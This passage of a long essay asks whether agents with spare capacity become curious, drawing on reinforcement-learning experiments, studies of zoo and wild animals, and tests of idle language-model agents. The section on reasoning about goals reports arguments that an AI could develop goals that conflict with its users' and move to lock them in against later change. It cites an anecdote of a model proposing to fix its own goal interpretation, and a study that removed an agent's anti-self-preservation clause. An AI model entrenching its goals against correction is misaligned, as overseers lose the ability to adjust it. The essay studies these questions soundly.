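This poses a difficulty for the proposal. An agent that can plan nine steps ahead in a world that never requires more than eight has spare capacity, at least in its planning, and in that case its designer has no reason to make it curious. If designers and natural selection add curiosity to make up for an agent's limits, then agents with spare capacity should need less of it.

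These experiments don't refute the proposal that curiosity appears without anyone adding it, because they measured only whether adding it was worthwhile. The agent that couldn't plan gained nothing from the reward for variety, so some capacity was necessary before curiosity was useful, and the benefit didn't decline steadily as capacity grew. The experiments also used a very small world of nine squares. A household robot with half its memory empty is still far from having no limits, because it can't predict where the next leak will be. The results do undermine the natural assumption that a larger mind must be more curious.

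Because of its limits, an agent can even do better with less curiosity. Sorg and colleagues built another small world with a dark room in the middle, where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart. When rewarded only for food, it kept walking in and coming out on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. The best reward included a large penalty for being where its predictions kept going wrong and a small bonus for trying things it had rarely tried. With that reward, the agent took the long way round and ate about 90 meals per 1,000 steps instead of 14. A reward for surprise might well have drawn it into the dark room.

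### Goals the designer gives and goals the designer has

Sorg and colleagues distinguish the designer's goals from the agent's. The two can differ even when everything goes as planned, as they did for the engineer who rewarded better predictions to get better housework. The designer objection tends to treat them as the same. The forager's taste for variety did come from its designers, but their only goal was for it to eat worms.

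Designers may also cause goals they never intended. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that training could leave a model with internal goals that extend beyond the situations it was trained on and conflict with what people want. The usual precedent is human evolution. The essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* describes people as wanting good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. In the ancestral environment, acting on these wants led people to have many descendants. The invention of birth control showed that descendants were never quite what people wanted.

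Unplanned valuations can appear in simulations too. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents that kept up their energy lived longer and had more children. Reward functions started out random, and each child inherited its parent's with some mutations. A liking for food evolved, as expected. Some agents also evolved a slight dislike of moving, which makes sense because moving uses energy. Others evolved a strong liking for it, which could make them too active to forage efficiently.

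The researchers designed that world, but they didn't choose the liking for movement and were surprised to find it. The liking is restlessness rather than curiosity, since a household robot that had it might pace the landing all afternoon and learn nothing about the piano. Still, it is an example of a designed process producing a valuation that the designers had not intended.

### Agents that set their own goals

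An agent can also add to its goals during its life. Forestier's robot, which progressed from joystick to crane to ball, chose its own targets for each object. Singh, Barto and Chentanez worked on agents that build hierarchies of reusable skills, in which each skill can become part of a more complicated one. Barto explains that an agent with a stock of skills can combine them to meet a new problem instead of starting from its most basic movements. New skills also give the agent new goals, since a robot can't sensibly set out to clear the gutters until it can climb a ladder.

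An agent's preferences can change even if the rule behind them stays fixed. Barto describes a 1957 experiment in which Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats in a figure-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes, which look almost constant to a running rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which flicker past. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, but rats that began with the vertical stripes rarely switched. When the researchers compared horizontal stripes with plain walls, the rats moved toward the stripes, so they were not simply drawn to vertical lines.

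Dember and Earl proposed that animals prefer things slightly more complex than they are used to, and that a pattern seems simpler with experience. An engineer could quickly program a robot to follow that rule without being able to predict what it would be studying five years later.

A good reason to call the goals the robot's own is that they grew out of its particular history and explain what it does next. Their unpredictability isn't enough, since dice are unpredictable too. If the robot has spent three winters dealing with damp in a cellar and now wants the cellar dry by spring, that goal explains its behaviour better than anything about the manufacturer, who may not know the cellar exists.

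### Arguing oneself into a different goal

An agent that can reason might reconsider the goals it started with. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Seth Herd imagines this happening to an artificial general intelligence (an AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of thinking) built on a language model. A user asks it to find out how good a product is. It splits the job into parts, such as sorting the real reviews from the fake ones. After finishing each part, it asks what the part was for, which leads it back to the user's request. It could then stop and hand over the results, or it could ask why it was following the user's request.

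Herd thinks a capable agent would sometimes take the second course, because developers train such systems to work out what their subgoals are for, and no sharp line separates a subgoal from a user's request. The agent's highest goals are also vague, because they exist only as habits left by training. Herd suggests the agent might conclude that its goal really is to follow instructions, that it can supply goals perfectly well without people, or that being harmless means forcing people to be safe.

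It might then try to make its conclusion permanent. An agent with several open-ended goals has to decide how to divide its efforts, and may notice that a later change of mind would put its most important goal at risk. Herd compares fixing the goals in this way to a liquid becoming solid. In a test session, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 suggested, unprompted, that it might prevent its future self from changing how it interpreted its goals. That is an anecdote, and as of September 2025 Herd had found no experiments that directly studied what happens when a model reasons about its highest goals.

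Reasoning of this kind may change less than it seems to. A person can conclude that thirst isn't worth obeying and still be thirsty. Similarly, a robot might write in its notes that damp doesn't matter while its standing signal kept marking damp as bad. Its conclusion would affect its behavior only if it tended to act on its notes, and that tendency would also come from training.

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, doubts that AI systems have goals of their own. He argues that animals' abilities all developed to help them survive and reproduce, because every animal descends from ancestors that lived long enough to have offspring. AI developers instead keep whatever parameters and designs perform well at useful tasks, and they don't select for a system's own survival. Drexler thinks this is closer to breeding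 dogs and cattle than to evolution in the wild. It produces what he calls *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

Drexler applies this to reinforcement learning too. The reward function supplies the goals from outside during training, and a system trained to win a game hasn't been trained to want to play. By the same reasoning, a robot that folds laundry well has no wish for more laundry, and it would stand idle by its charger once the laundry was done.

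The title is stronger than the argument. In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay, renamed it *The Resource Frame*, and added a list of claims he isn't making, including that AI systems can't pursue goals. In both versions, he says they can come to pursue goals in several ways, including reinforcement learning in an environment, designs that keep a goal active over time, and imitation. Language models learn from text by people who have ambitions and want to go on living, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context brings them out. Drexler argues that such goals depend on particular choices by developers, so developers can change them.

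So Drexler and Herd disagree less than their titles suggest. Herd's agent has long tasks, a lasting memory and extensive training in reasoning about subgoals, and Drexler would probably agree that such a system is likely to develop goals. They disagree about how likely developers are to build it and how easily developers could correct it afterwards. Drexler's account doesn't count against the proposal either, because a system that values nothing between tasks lacks one of the three ingredients.

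### Three degrees of self-direction

People who say a machine directs itself may mean any of three abilities, and the designer objection applies to them very differently.

*Choosing what to learn* is the most modest of these, and the objection doesn't affect it, because learning counts as self-directed wherever the standard came from. A student who chooses between Greek and geology is still choosing, even if the school decided that both were worth teaching.

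*Choosing goals* goes further. The robot takes on a project that nobody assigned, such as getting the cellar dry by spring, and the project governs what it does for months. The objection is partly right here, since the project appeals to the robot because the designer gave it a dislike of damage. But the designer didn't choose the project, may not know about it, and might well object to its cost. The goal is therefore the robot's, even though it arose from the designer's influence.

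*Revising the valuation* is the most ambitious, and the objection to it is the strongest. Suppose the robot alters its own signal so that damp no longer counts as bad. If it did so because worrying about damp took time from the birds, then one part of its valuation overruled another, and both parts came from outside. If it had no reason, the change was an accident rather than self-direction. Either way, the robot can't have chosen the standard it started with. As the titanium cube example suggested, an agent with one clear goal would also have good reason to leave it alone. Revision is more likely where the goals are vague or in conflict, as in Herd's example.

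The objection therefore shows that an agent couldn't choose all of its own values, but it doesn't prove that the designer controls which values the agent ends up with. After many revisions, each made for reasons the agent had at the time, little of the original set might be left.

People don't choose everything they value either. Barto interprets the psychological evidence as showing that evolution built in the rewards for exploring. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Exploring also keeps its appeal without continued pairing with food, whereas a reward that an animal has learned to associate with food loses its appeal unless the two keep occurring together. So if curiosity belonged to whatever supplied the values behind it, the retired accountant's interest in beetles would belong to natural selection.

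Barto compares intrinsic motivation to basic research. Governments fund basic research because it eventually proves useful, though no one can say when or how, and the scientists doing it may have no interest in its uses. It would be odd to say that a scientist's interest in beetle wings really belonged to the government that funded the work.

The comparison with evolution fails in one respect, because a manufacturer, unlike natural selection, has wishes and can change the robot's goals partway through its life. The goals could be the robot's own in every sense that a person's are, but it would keep them only as long as the manufacturer allowed. If customers complain that the robot spends its afternoons watching birds, the next update can lower the weight on novelty, and within a week the robot may have no interest in the feeder.

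## What animals and people do when their needs are met

A zoo orangutan has free time every day, much like the household robot on its free afternoon. Keepers feed it, no predators hunt it, and it has a good memory and strong likes and dislikes. If pressing demands suppress curiosity, it should explore more than a wild orangutan that has to find its own fruit.

Both the proposal and the view that curiosity is a built-in drive predict this, so comparing zoo animals with wild ones can't decide between them. The comparison does test an older idea, that a comfortable animal has no reason to do anything.

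### Hull's contented animal

Clark Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the late 1930s and the 1940s, according to the textbook page *Competence motivation*. In *drive reduction theory*, a bodily need such as lack of food produces a drive, an unpleasant tension that makes the animal active. Whatever relieves the tension becomes a habit. Hull multiplied the two:

tendency to act = strength of habit × drive

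A rat that knows a maze thoroughly but has just eaten has a strong habit and a drive near zero. The product of the two is near zero, so the rat should stay where it is. By the same reasoning, the robot should stand by its charger until six.

In *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, the psychologist Hebb (1955) compares the animal in drive theories to a car, with drives as the engine and habits as the separate steering. He thinks early work on nerve fibres strengthened this view because it made nerve cells seem inactive until something outside them set them off.

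Hull's theory could account for animals that explored even when their needs were met. If exploring has often led to food, it may take on some of food's appeal, giving the animal a learned drive to explore. This is close to the view that curiosity is a means to other ends. To seriously challenge the theory, an experimenter had to show that an animal that wasn't hungry would still do something that had never led to food.

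### Latches, windows and clean bedding

Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle that opened only if they worked its six catches, clasps and levers in the right order. Nagel (2023) notes in *Natural curiosity* that the monkeys could see from the start that it held no food. They worked at the puzzle until they could solve it with high accuracy, and Harlow thought their learning curve looked just like that of hungry or thirsty animals.

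Robert Butler, who worked with Harlow, found that monkeys living in dim quarters quickly learned to solve puzzles that gave them access to a door looking into the next room. The sight of a toy train was a strong incentive, and the sight of a bowl of fruit was a weaker one, according to the caption in Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*. If looking had been attractive only through its association with food, one would expect the fruit to have done better. A follower of Hull could still say that a dim box creates a need for stimulation and that the view relieves it.

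Daniel Berlyne collected evidence that was harder for the older theories to explain. Exploring begins early in life, as Barto points out about children, and animals sometimes attend to new or complicated things when doing so is dangerous, or when they could be eating or drinking instead. Berlyne called all this "rather embarrassing" for the older theories, though he didn't think animals were after knowledge. He thought they had *perceptual* curiosity, which aims at stimulation that carries information, and that only people also had *epistemic* curiosity, which aims at knowledge. Nagel thinks this distinction depends on an odd definition of knowledge and that animals want knowledge too.

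Some of the clearest cases come from rats. Nagel describes a 1925 experiment in which rats went without food for 24 hours and then returned to their cages, where food was waiting. If the bedding had been changed in the meantime, they explored it before eating. Other rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty crossed a painfully electrified floor to reach new areas. Hebb mentions unpublished work in which rats could take a short, direct path to food or a longer, varied one that involved a search, and very often took the longer one.

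These results are hard to explain with Hull's theory, but they don't fit neatly with the proposal either. A rat that inspects its bedding after a day without food is exploring before its needs are met. In one experiment, octopuses handled plastic toys equally often whether they were hungry or full, although they handled food more when hungry. These results don't refute the proposal, which is only that surplus is enough for curiosity, because the animals may have become curious for another reason.

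Monkeys don't always investigate without a reward. The Yale Daily News reported on experiments with a machine that lit up and made a sound when the right toys set it off, and sometimes gave out food as well. The monkeys tried combinations of toys when they could get food, but didn't investigate in the same way when the researchers took the food dispenser away. Harlow's latches gave monkeys something to do with their fingers at every step, while the machine mainly gave them a cause to work out. That may be why the latches held their interest without food and the machine didn't, though no one has shown this.

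Drive theorists responded by adding exploration, manipulation and curiosity to their list of drives. But according to Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), Robert Woodworth's work in 1918 had implied that needs like hunger often interrupt exploration and don't power it. The proposal treats task drives the same way, but Woodworth counted the tendency to explore as part of an animal's "native equipment", so on that account, removing the interruption lets the animal do something it was already inclined to do.

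### Orangutans in the forest and the zoo

In *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans*, Forss, Schuppli and colleagues (2015) put unfamiliar objects on platforms in the forest canopy and filmed them with motion-triggered cameras. Over several months, the wild orangutans gradually came closer but avoided touching anything. Orangutans in two zoos approached new objects immediately.

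This could be a difference in fear rather than curiosity. Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025), in *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects*, avoided this problem by recording what Sumatran orangutans did with objects they encountered every day. For wild orangutans these were bark, leaves, fungi and old nests, and for zoo orangutans they included toys and feeding devices that keepers regularly provided. The researchers recorded about 12,000 occasions when an animal handled an object while inspecting it, excluding feeding and nest building.

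The zoo orangutans explored more often than the wild ones. As a group they used 123 different exploratory actions, compared with 63 in the wild. Of these, 13 involved tools, compared with 3 in the wild. The zoo orangutans also used more actions on natural objects that both groups had, so the toys don't account for the whole difference. But once an orangutan started exploring something, it typically kept going for about 30 seconds in either setting.

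The best evidence for an effect of free time comes from comparing wild and zoo orangutans around the age when wild ones have to start feeding themselves. Below the age of four, when both groups are still suckling, the difference in exploration was smaller. At about eight, when wild orangutans finish weaning, they almost stopped exploring, while zoo orangutans of the same age still explored a great deal. In the wild, a younger sibling usually arrives at around this age and might distract them, but zoo siblings arrive even sooner and the zoo orangutans kept exploring.

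Some of the gap may arise simply because wild orangutans spend most of their lives in trees and need their hands to hold on, while an orangutan sitting on the floor of an enclosure has both hands free.

### What else a zoo provides

According to the *free-time hypothesis*, captive animals explore more because they don't have to spend the day looking for food, mates and shelter. The related *excess-energy hypothesis* is that they explore more because of the calories they save. Zoos also remove predators, surround the animals with people, and give them manufactured objects that are nearly always harmless. Any of these might make an animal bolder or more interested in new things.

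*Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* (Forss, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues, 2021) tried to separate the effect of spare time from the effect of human contact. It compared vervets in South Africa: two groups in a sanctuary, four wild groups that were used to researchers, and one wild group that ran away from people. Each group encountered eight unfamiliar things, including toy cars, seashells, popcorn and canned sardines. The sanctuary monkeys approached them most often, the wild group that ran away from people approached least often, and the other wild groups were in between.

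Wild monkeys that are used to people and wild monkeys that avoid them both have to find food and watch for eagles and pythons, so free time can't easily explain the difference between them. Forss and colleagues concluded that familiarity with people and their belongings was the main cause. Their conclusion seems too confident because it relies on one group of 11 monkeys that avoided people, and the difference between that group and the other wild monkeys was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The monkeys that were used to people also had researchers standing nearby, whom they may have associated with corn.

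The rest of the vervet data is mixed. The researchers had an unfamiliar man approach each group except the one that fled from people, and measured what share of the monkeys came within a metre of him. Groups that were bolder with the man handled the new objects more, even the seashells, but didn't approach the objects more often. Tree cover made no difference to how often wild monkeys approached, which counts a little against safety as the explanation.

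Captive orangutans allow a different test because people feed all of them. Damerius, Forss and colleagues (2017), in *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans*, gave 103 of them a box of honey that they could reach with sticks and a rope. Only ten managed the hardest part, feeding the rope into a curved channel. Orangutans that responded more positively to an unfamiliar person explored the box in more ways, and those that explored it in more ways were better at solving the task. Whether they lived in a zoo or a rehabilitation station didn't predict how well they did.

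The link with people was modest, accounting for 11 per cent of the variation in how many ways the orangutans explored. Still, orangutans whose meals were provided differed greatly in curiosity, so free time leaves much of the difference unexplained. The few that had grown up in the forest before reaching a station were slow to touch new food and objects or ignored them, and showed little interest in people, however long they had been there. Damerius and colleagues suspect that contact with people has to come early in life to affect curiosity. They think people take over the role of the mother and other experienced orangutans, from whom a young orangutan in the forest learns what is worth handling.

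In other species, captive animals don't consistently solve problems better than wild ones. Forss and colleagues cite evidence that captive hyenas were less wary and more exploratory than wild ones and did better on some problems. But wild Mexican jays solved problems faster than captive jays, and wild-caught and laboratory-raised Goffin's cockatoos differed mainly in their willingness to take part.

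### More fruit, longer looks

A wild population allows a cleaner comparison in one respect, because the animals' food supply changes while their contact with people stays roughly the same. In *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans' curiosity*, Schuppli, Nellissen and colleagues (2023) hung a honey-filled log in the trees near wild Sumatran orangutans that were resting or feeding calmly. They did this 170 times with 23 animals and compared the results with the share of trees in fruit that month.

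When fruit was plentiful, the orangutans looked at the log for longer, as the free-time hypothesis predicts, but they also took longer to approach it. Hungry orangutans may have been in more of a hurry to get honey, in which case how quickly they approached is a poor measure of curiosity and how long they looked is a better one. Schuppli and colleagues cite wild chimpanzees that were more likely to explore a new way of getting food when they were short of energy, and there the reward was also food.

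The orangutans touched the log in only 14 trials (8 per cent), even though the researchers had chosen moments when the animals were at ease. In 11 of those trials, a companion that had also approached the log was present. Free time in the middle of the day evidently isn't enough to make a wild orangutan handle a strange object. The study can't show the effect of real hunger, because this forest is unusually rich in fruit.

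Age had a larger effect than fruit. Young orangutans looked at the log for an average of 233 seconds, mothers for 103 and adult males for 34. Schuppli and colleagues think natural selection has made young animals exploratory because they have so much to learn. Free time seems a less likely explanation, even though mothers have young to look after, because half of the young orangutans in the study were already ranging and feeding on their own.

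When Lynda Sharpe and colleagues gave extra food to wild meerkats in the Kalahari, the animals they fed played more. Because the researchers controlled the food, this is better evidence that food affects play than a comparison of zoo and wild animals would be. The result fits the surplus theories of play, but it doesn't show that extra food makes meerkats curious, because they can wrestle without finding anything out.

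The evidence on brain size is weaker. Andrew Iwaniuk and colleagues found that orders of mammals with larger brains for their bodies tended to play more, but the pattern didn't hold when they compared species within an order. We would learn little about spare capacity even from a perfect correlation, because an animal with a complicated life may need all of its big brain's capacity.

### People paid to do nothing

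For people, need may reduce free time and spare capacity together. The primatologist Carel van Schaik, in Scientific American's *Where Creativity Comes From*, rejects the idea that invention comes from necessity. A passage on the blog Isegoria makes the same case for people, on the grounds that a mind constantly occupied with finding food or paying bills has little capacity left for anything long-term. If so, meeting people's needs increases their free time and spare capacity at once, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered.

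Hebb describes an experiment in which Bexton, Heron and Scott paid Canadian students $20 a day, far more than they could earn elsewhere, to see nothing and to hear and touch very little for 24 hours a day. The students had food whenever they asked for it. They were content for perhaps four to eight hours and then became increasingly unhappy. Some asked 15 to 20 times in 30 hours to hear a recorded talk on the dangers of alcohol, written for six-year-olds. Others kept asking for an old stock-market report. One student who needed the money left for a hard-labour job that paid $7 or $8 a day.

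The result counted against Hull's theory, which predicted that comfortable people would be content. It also troubled Hebb, who had theorized that the brain is naturally active and needs no drive to start it, only something to direct its activity. Of the older psychological theories, Hebb's comes closest to the idea that a mind whose needs are met will find itself something to do. Hebb reasoned that if his theory were right, the students should have been able to go on thinking, but after four or five hours they reported that they couldn't follow a connected train of thought.

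The students had human memories and feelings and nothing pressing to do, and they wanted stimulation of almost any kind. Someone who plays the same talk for the fifteenth time isn't learning much from it. But the students had hardly anything else to choose from, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with a library. It does suggest that boredom is itself a demand. A person who picks up a book to escape boredom is no longer free of pressing demands, and a defender of the proposal would have to decide whether that counts.

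In an earlier experiment of Hebb's, a city school told its 600 or so pupils, aged 6 to 15, that they no longer had to work. Teachers sent anyone who disturbed the others out to play, and rewarded good behaviour with more work. In a day or two all the pupils found that they preferred working, within limits, and they learned more arithmetic than pupils had in previous years. This gives some support to the idea that demands get in the way of learning, though treating work as a privilege may have made it more attractive. The school also still supplied the subjects, so the pupils may not have become curious about anything it didn't teach.

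### What an animal would have to do

These studies make it fairly likely that removing demands lets some animals explore more. The weaning data and the longer looks in fruit-rich months support this, even after allowing for human contact. But all these animals belong to species shaped by natural selection, and most of them probably liked novelty before their needs were met. An animal that explores once it is no longer hungry may be showing a liking that hunger had suppressed. None of the evidence shows that surplus creates a liking for novelty in an animal that lacked one.

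Other animals had spare capacity but did little with it. Nagel describes a survey in which researchers put blocks, chains and rubber tubing into the cages of more than 200 species of zoo animal. Primates and carnivores responded most, and most reptiles showed less interest. One hedgehog chewed the objects and carried them about, while another only bristled. These aren't clear counterexamples, because the objects suited some bodies better than others, and nobody knows how much spare capacity a hedgehog has. The forest-raised orangutans at the rehabilitation stations come closer to being one, because their species can be very curious. A defender could reply that the orangutans were still afraid, and that fear places demands on an animal even when there is no danger.

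A more informative experiment would vary spare capacity while keeping everything else the same. Suppose two groups of rats run the same 50 mazes, but only one group has to keep remembering all the routes to get its food. Afterwards, both groups have the same meals, company and free time. If the rats with less to remember explored more widely, spare capacity would have had an effect of its own. That would still be release, though, because rats already like exploring.

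An experiment could show that spare capacity creates curiosity only if the animals weren't curious to begin with. Breeders might select rats over many generations for indifference to new things, while checking that they still remembered well and still cared about warmth, food and company. The experimenters would then give the rats free time and make sure that nothing they discovered led to any of those comforts. If the rats still began to investigate one unrelated thing after another, neither a built-in drive nor a learned payoff would easily explain it. It would be hard to prove that the breeding had worked, because a rat's interest in novelty isn't a single number that someone can set to zero.

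## What language-model agents do when given no task

A language model computes only when a program sends it text, and it stops once it has replied. To find out what a language-model agent does without a task, an experimenter therefore has to build a loop that keeps prompting it, and has to write the text used as a prompt.

Even so, these agents are the closest existing match to the idle household robot. Their parameters give them enormous representational capacity, and an experimenter can give them a blank notebook and no task. They also avoid the main complication in the animal evidence, which is that natural selection gave animals a liking for novelty. But their training on human writing causes a similar complication. It also isn't obvious that they have a valuation.

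### An endless loop with a notebook

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, modified a common agent design called ReAct, in which a model writes out some reasoning, uses a tool, reads the result and reasons again. Such an agent normally stops when it finishes its task. Szeider's program instead ran the agent again after each response and gave it its earlier messages and reasoning.

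The agent could write, search and delete entries in a memory that lasted from one cycle to the next. It could also send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It couldn't run programs or change anything outside the experiment. If its reflections became repetitive, the program sent it a notice but let it continue. This was a mild, built-in push toward novelty, though it was rarely triggered in runs this short.

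The agent's prompt included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want." It also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", explained the cycles, the memory and the operator, and specified that the agent "must proactively choose what to explore". It contained a warning not to mistake the operator's messages for the prompt, followed by "Enjoy!"

Szeider ran six models, all since superseded, three times each, with ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In *systematic production*, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In *methodological self-inquiry*, it ran experiments on its own behaviour. In *recursive conceptualization*, it philosophised about its own nature.

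| Model | Production | Self-inquiry | Conceptualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 run took up ant colonies. It described how ants find routes by laying scent, came up with a "negative" scent to mark paths to avoid, turned this into an algorithm, and analysed a small mathematical model of it. Then it wrote a simulation in Python. Since it couldn't run the program, it traced the steps in text and found four bugs.

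A Gemini run tried to predict its own behavior. It wrote that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability, but it read its own notes instead, so in its next experiment it predicted only the type of action. An Opus run began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. It went on to Gödel's theorems, chaos theory and a theory of consciousness, and applied each to itself.

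The proposal predicts that an agent's curiosity will be self-directed and general. These agents did choose their own subjects, but it is more doubtful that their interests were general. In 11 of the 18 runs, the agent's main subject was itself. In the Opus run, the agent drew on as many fields as a curious person might, but it applied them all to one question, and ten cycles were too few to show whether it would have moved on to another.

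The agents' surroundings may explain some of this. An agent that can't open a file or run a program has little to investigate except its notes, its own behaviour and the operator. Hebb's students, who had almost nothing to look at, asked for the same recorded talk again and again. But GPT-5 and o3 were just as isolated and still built things, so isolation can't explain why the models differed.

The operator also had some influence. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the experiment was about what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it. When the operator questioned the Opus agent's use of Gödel, the agent turned to scientific theories. Szeider also used settings that make a model's output less varied, so it isn't very surprising that three runs of the same model resembled each other. But Grok 4, which had the least variable setting,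 still showed all three patterns.

Every agent started with the same memory tool, but GPT-5 wrote an average of about 22,800 characters to memory per run and Grok 4 about 2,300. Having room for notes evidently didn't determine how much an agent wrote.

### A computer and no assignment

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, more to explore. Their agent could run code and list, read and write files in the folder that held its source code. If no user gave it a task, it had to propose one, solve it and save a summary to a long-term memory file. They also prompted it to be curious and to read the files around it.

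Over many runs without supervision, the agent built a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that tested for perfect squares. These are standard exercises for people learning to program, and Nachkov and colleagues trace them to the model's training data. The agent repeated some tasks because it had failed to record that it had finished them, or had saved the answer without the question. It chose the most varied tasks when told to save the task, the action and the outcome together.

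When a user asked for something more novel, the agent complied on the next run. But it didn't save the request, so the effect soon faded.

The most important result for the proposal is that the agent didn't list or read the files at all unless the prompt encouraged it to explore. With encouragement it did both, but it often got stuck rereading the same files. Removing the encouragement is close to setting β to zero, except that the encouragement was a sentence in the prompt rather than a reward. Nachkov and colleagues report observations rather than counts, and Qwen3-4B is a small model that also explored poorly in Ye and colleagues' test.

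In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (2026), the software engineer Changkun Ou tried something similar with stronger models. Ou gave each agent a clean computer and told it only to decide for itself what to do. After each round, the agent restarted, looked at what it had left behind, and chose its next goal. Anthropic's Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app. Ou started over many times from an empty machine, and each agent chose the same subject every time, though sometimes in a different programming language.

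Over 42 rounds, Claude added one shallow feature after another to its simulation, until it had a single unmanageable file tens of thousands of lines long. Ou then told another Claude agent to spend roughly 80 per cent of its effort consolidating and 20 per cent exploring. This agent moved on to more advanced kinds of cellular automata.

Both versions stayed with cellular automata. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a blog post that doesn't give the number of restarts, and Ou points out that having a terminal encourages an agent to write code. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with general curiosity, because an agent with a broad interest in the world would surely have tried something else on at least one of those empty machines.

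### Folders full of unfinished work

In a larger test, published in November as *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed ten models, most of them small or superseded, in folders that imitated the records of a public service. The four folders covered a city's participatory budget, a hospital's staffing plan, a college's course catalogue, and a programme for monitoring waterways. Each contained things worth noticing, such as overdue reviews and figures that didn't agree. Nothing in the folders changed unless the agent changed it.

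The agents got one of three open prompts: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do", or "You have no assigned task". A fourth prompt was a request for a short summary of the files. The agent could take up to 50 turns and end the run at any time.

Agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of the 1,800 runs with open prompts, but produced something or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. Kozachek and Srivastava class 80.3 per cent of the runs as idle, meaning the agent wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of turns or time.

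An agent that writes nothing is useless to a public service, but it could still be curious, just as a person can spend a whole afternoon reading in a library and produce nothing. Reading therefore matters more than writing for the proposal, and what the agents read suggests little curiosity. Across all the prompts, they spent 27.3 per cent of their turns rereading files and only 7.9 per cent reading a record for the first time. Each folder held about ten records, so an agent with 50 turns could soon run out of new ones. But an agent that valued learning would then have compared the figures or stopped, because it would learn little from rereading files that never change.

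Some agents did stop. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 read each file once, wrote that it now understood them, and finished on the ninth turn. Given the same folder and prompt, a Mistral model repeated itself for 50 turns and ended by rereading the introductory file it had opened on the first turn. In a typical run, a small Llama model spent 36 turns listing folders and created four empty folders and three copies of a nearly empty file.

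The summary task is the study's best evidence that demands reduce exploring. Agents read the records in only 50.0 per cent of runs when they had to write a summary, compared with 96.9 per cent when they had no task. Many agents summarised files they hadn't opened. Runs with a task also tended to be much shorter, which left less time for reading, so the task's true effect is probably smaller than this gap. As with the zoo orangutans, the effect doesn't show where the exploring came from.

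Giving the agents more material to explore hardly increased what they did on their own. They produced something in 18.7 per cent of open-ended runs, compared with 16.0 per cent in an earlier experiment with the same ten models and a nearly empty folder, a difference that is not statistically significant. They did, however, reread more when they had more material.

Results also varied widely between models. When told to do what they wanted in the budget folder, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote something specific about the records in 12 of 15 runs, and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, did so in 13, although 6 of those contained errors. Several of the other models wrote nothing in any run. Ye and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.5 explored far more thoroughly than a small model. It is therefore risky to assume that newer models would also just reread files.

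### Agents that stay on

An agent in everyday use may have something closer to free time. In one trial described in *GenericAgent* (2026), the agent started choosing its own work once its user had been away for more than 30 minutes, and continued overnight. But its developers had already decided what kinds of work it could choose. It picked from built-in "patrol and self-improvement routines", under a policy that allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance.

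For *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks with no assigned task. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and first had to undo some of its defaults, including a description of the agent as an assistant, a clause against self-preservation, and a tendency to stay quiet unless spoken to. An agent that sits silently between requests may therefore be following its instructions, so its silence is weak evidence against the idea that an agent with spare capacity would become curious on its own.

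Masumori and colleagues report that the agents shifted from reacting to events toward acting spontaneously. But the agents still faced pressing demands. Each had a fixed monthly budget, every call to the language model cost money, and an agent that spent everything counted as dead. At one stage the program woke the first agent, sami, every five minutes through the night, and sami spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep.

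After ten weeks, the largest themes in sami's memory included contact with other AIs, modifying itself, and failed attempts to make money, as one would expect from an agent that had to earn money. The researchers also kept adding parts during the experiment. The finished system included one process that suggested things to do and another that prompted the agent with reflective questions, so it is hard to say how much of the spontaneity came from the agents.

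### Daydreaming by design

Gwern Branwen's essay *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) proposes a way to use a language model's idle time. People keep thinking when they have nothing to think about, and a set of brain regions called the default mode network is most active then. Branwen finds that stray ideas stop coming during demanding work and sometimes surge during a break, as if they had been held back. This closely resembles the proposal's claim about task demands, but it is one person's impression.

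A language model has no such background activity, so Branwen suggests adding it. A program would draw two items at random from the model's memory and ask the model for a non-obvious connection between them. A second model would score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Ideas that scored well would go into the memory, where the program could later pair them with other items.

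It would be very hard to run out of pairs. A memory of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs, and each new item adds at least 1,000 more. Nearly all of them would be worthless, and Branwen guesses that searching them might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use.

The loop could produce breadth, because it would be as likely to pair beetles with Byzantine coins as with other beetles. But that breadth would come from a full memory, and an agent with a half-empty one would have fewer pairs to draw on. The loop also needs the critic to select which combinations to keep, since without it the system would save all of them or none. But the critic rewards novelty, among other things, and the proposal has to work without that reward.

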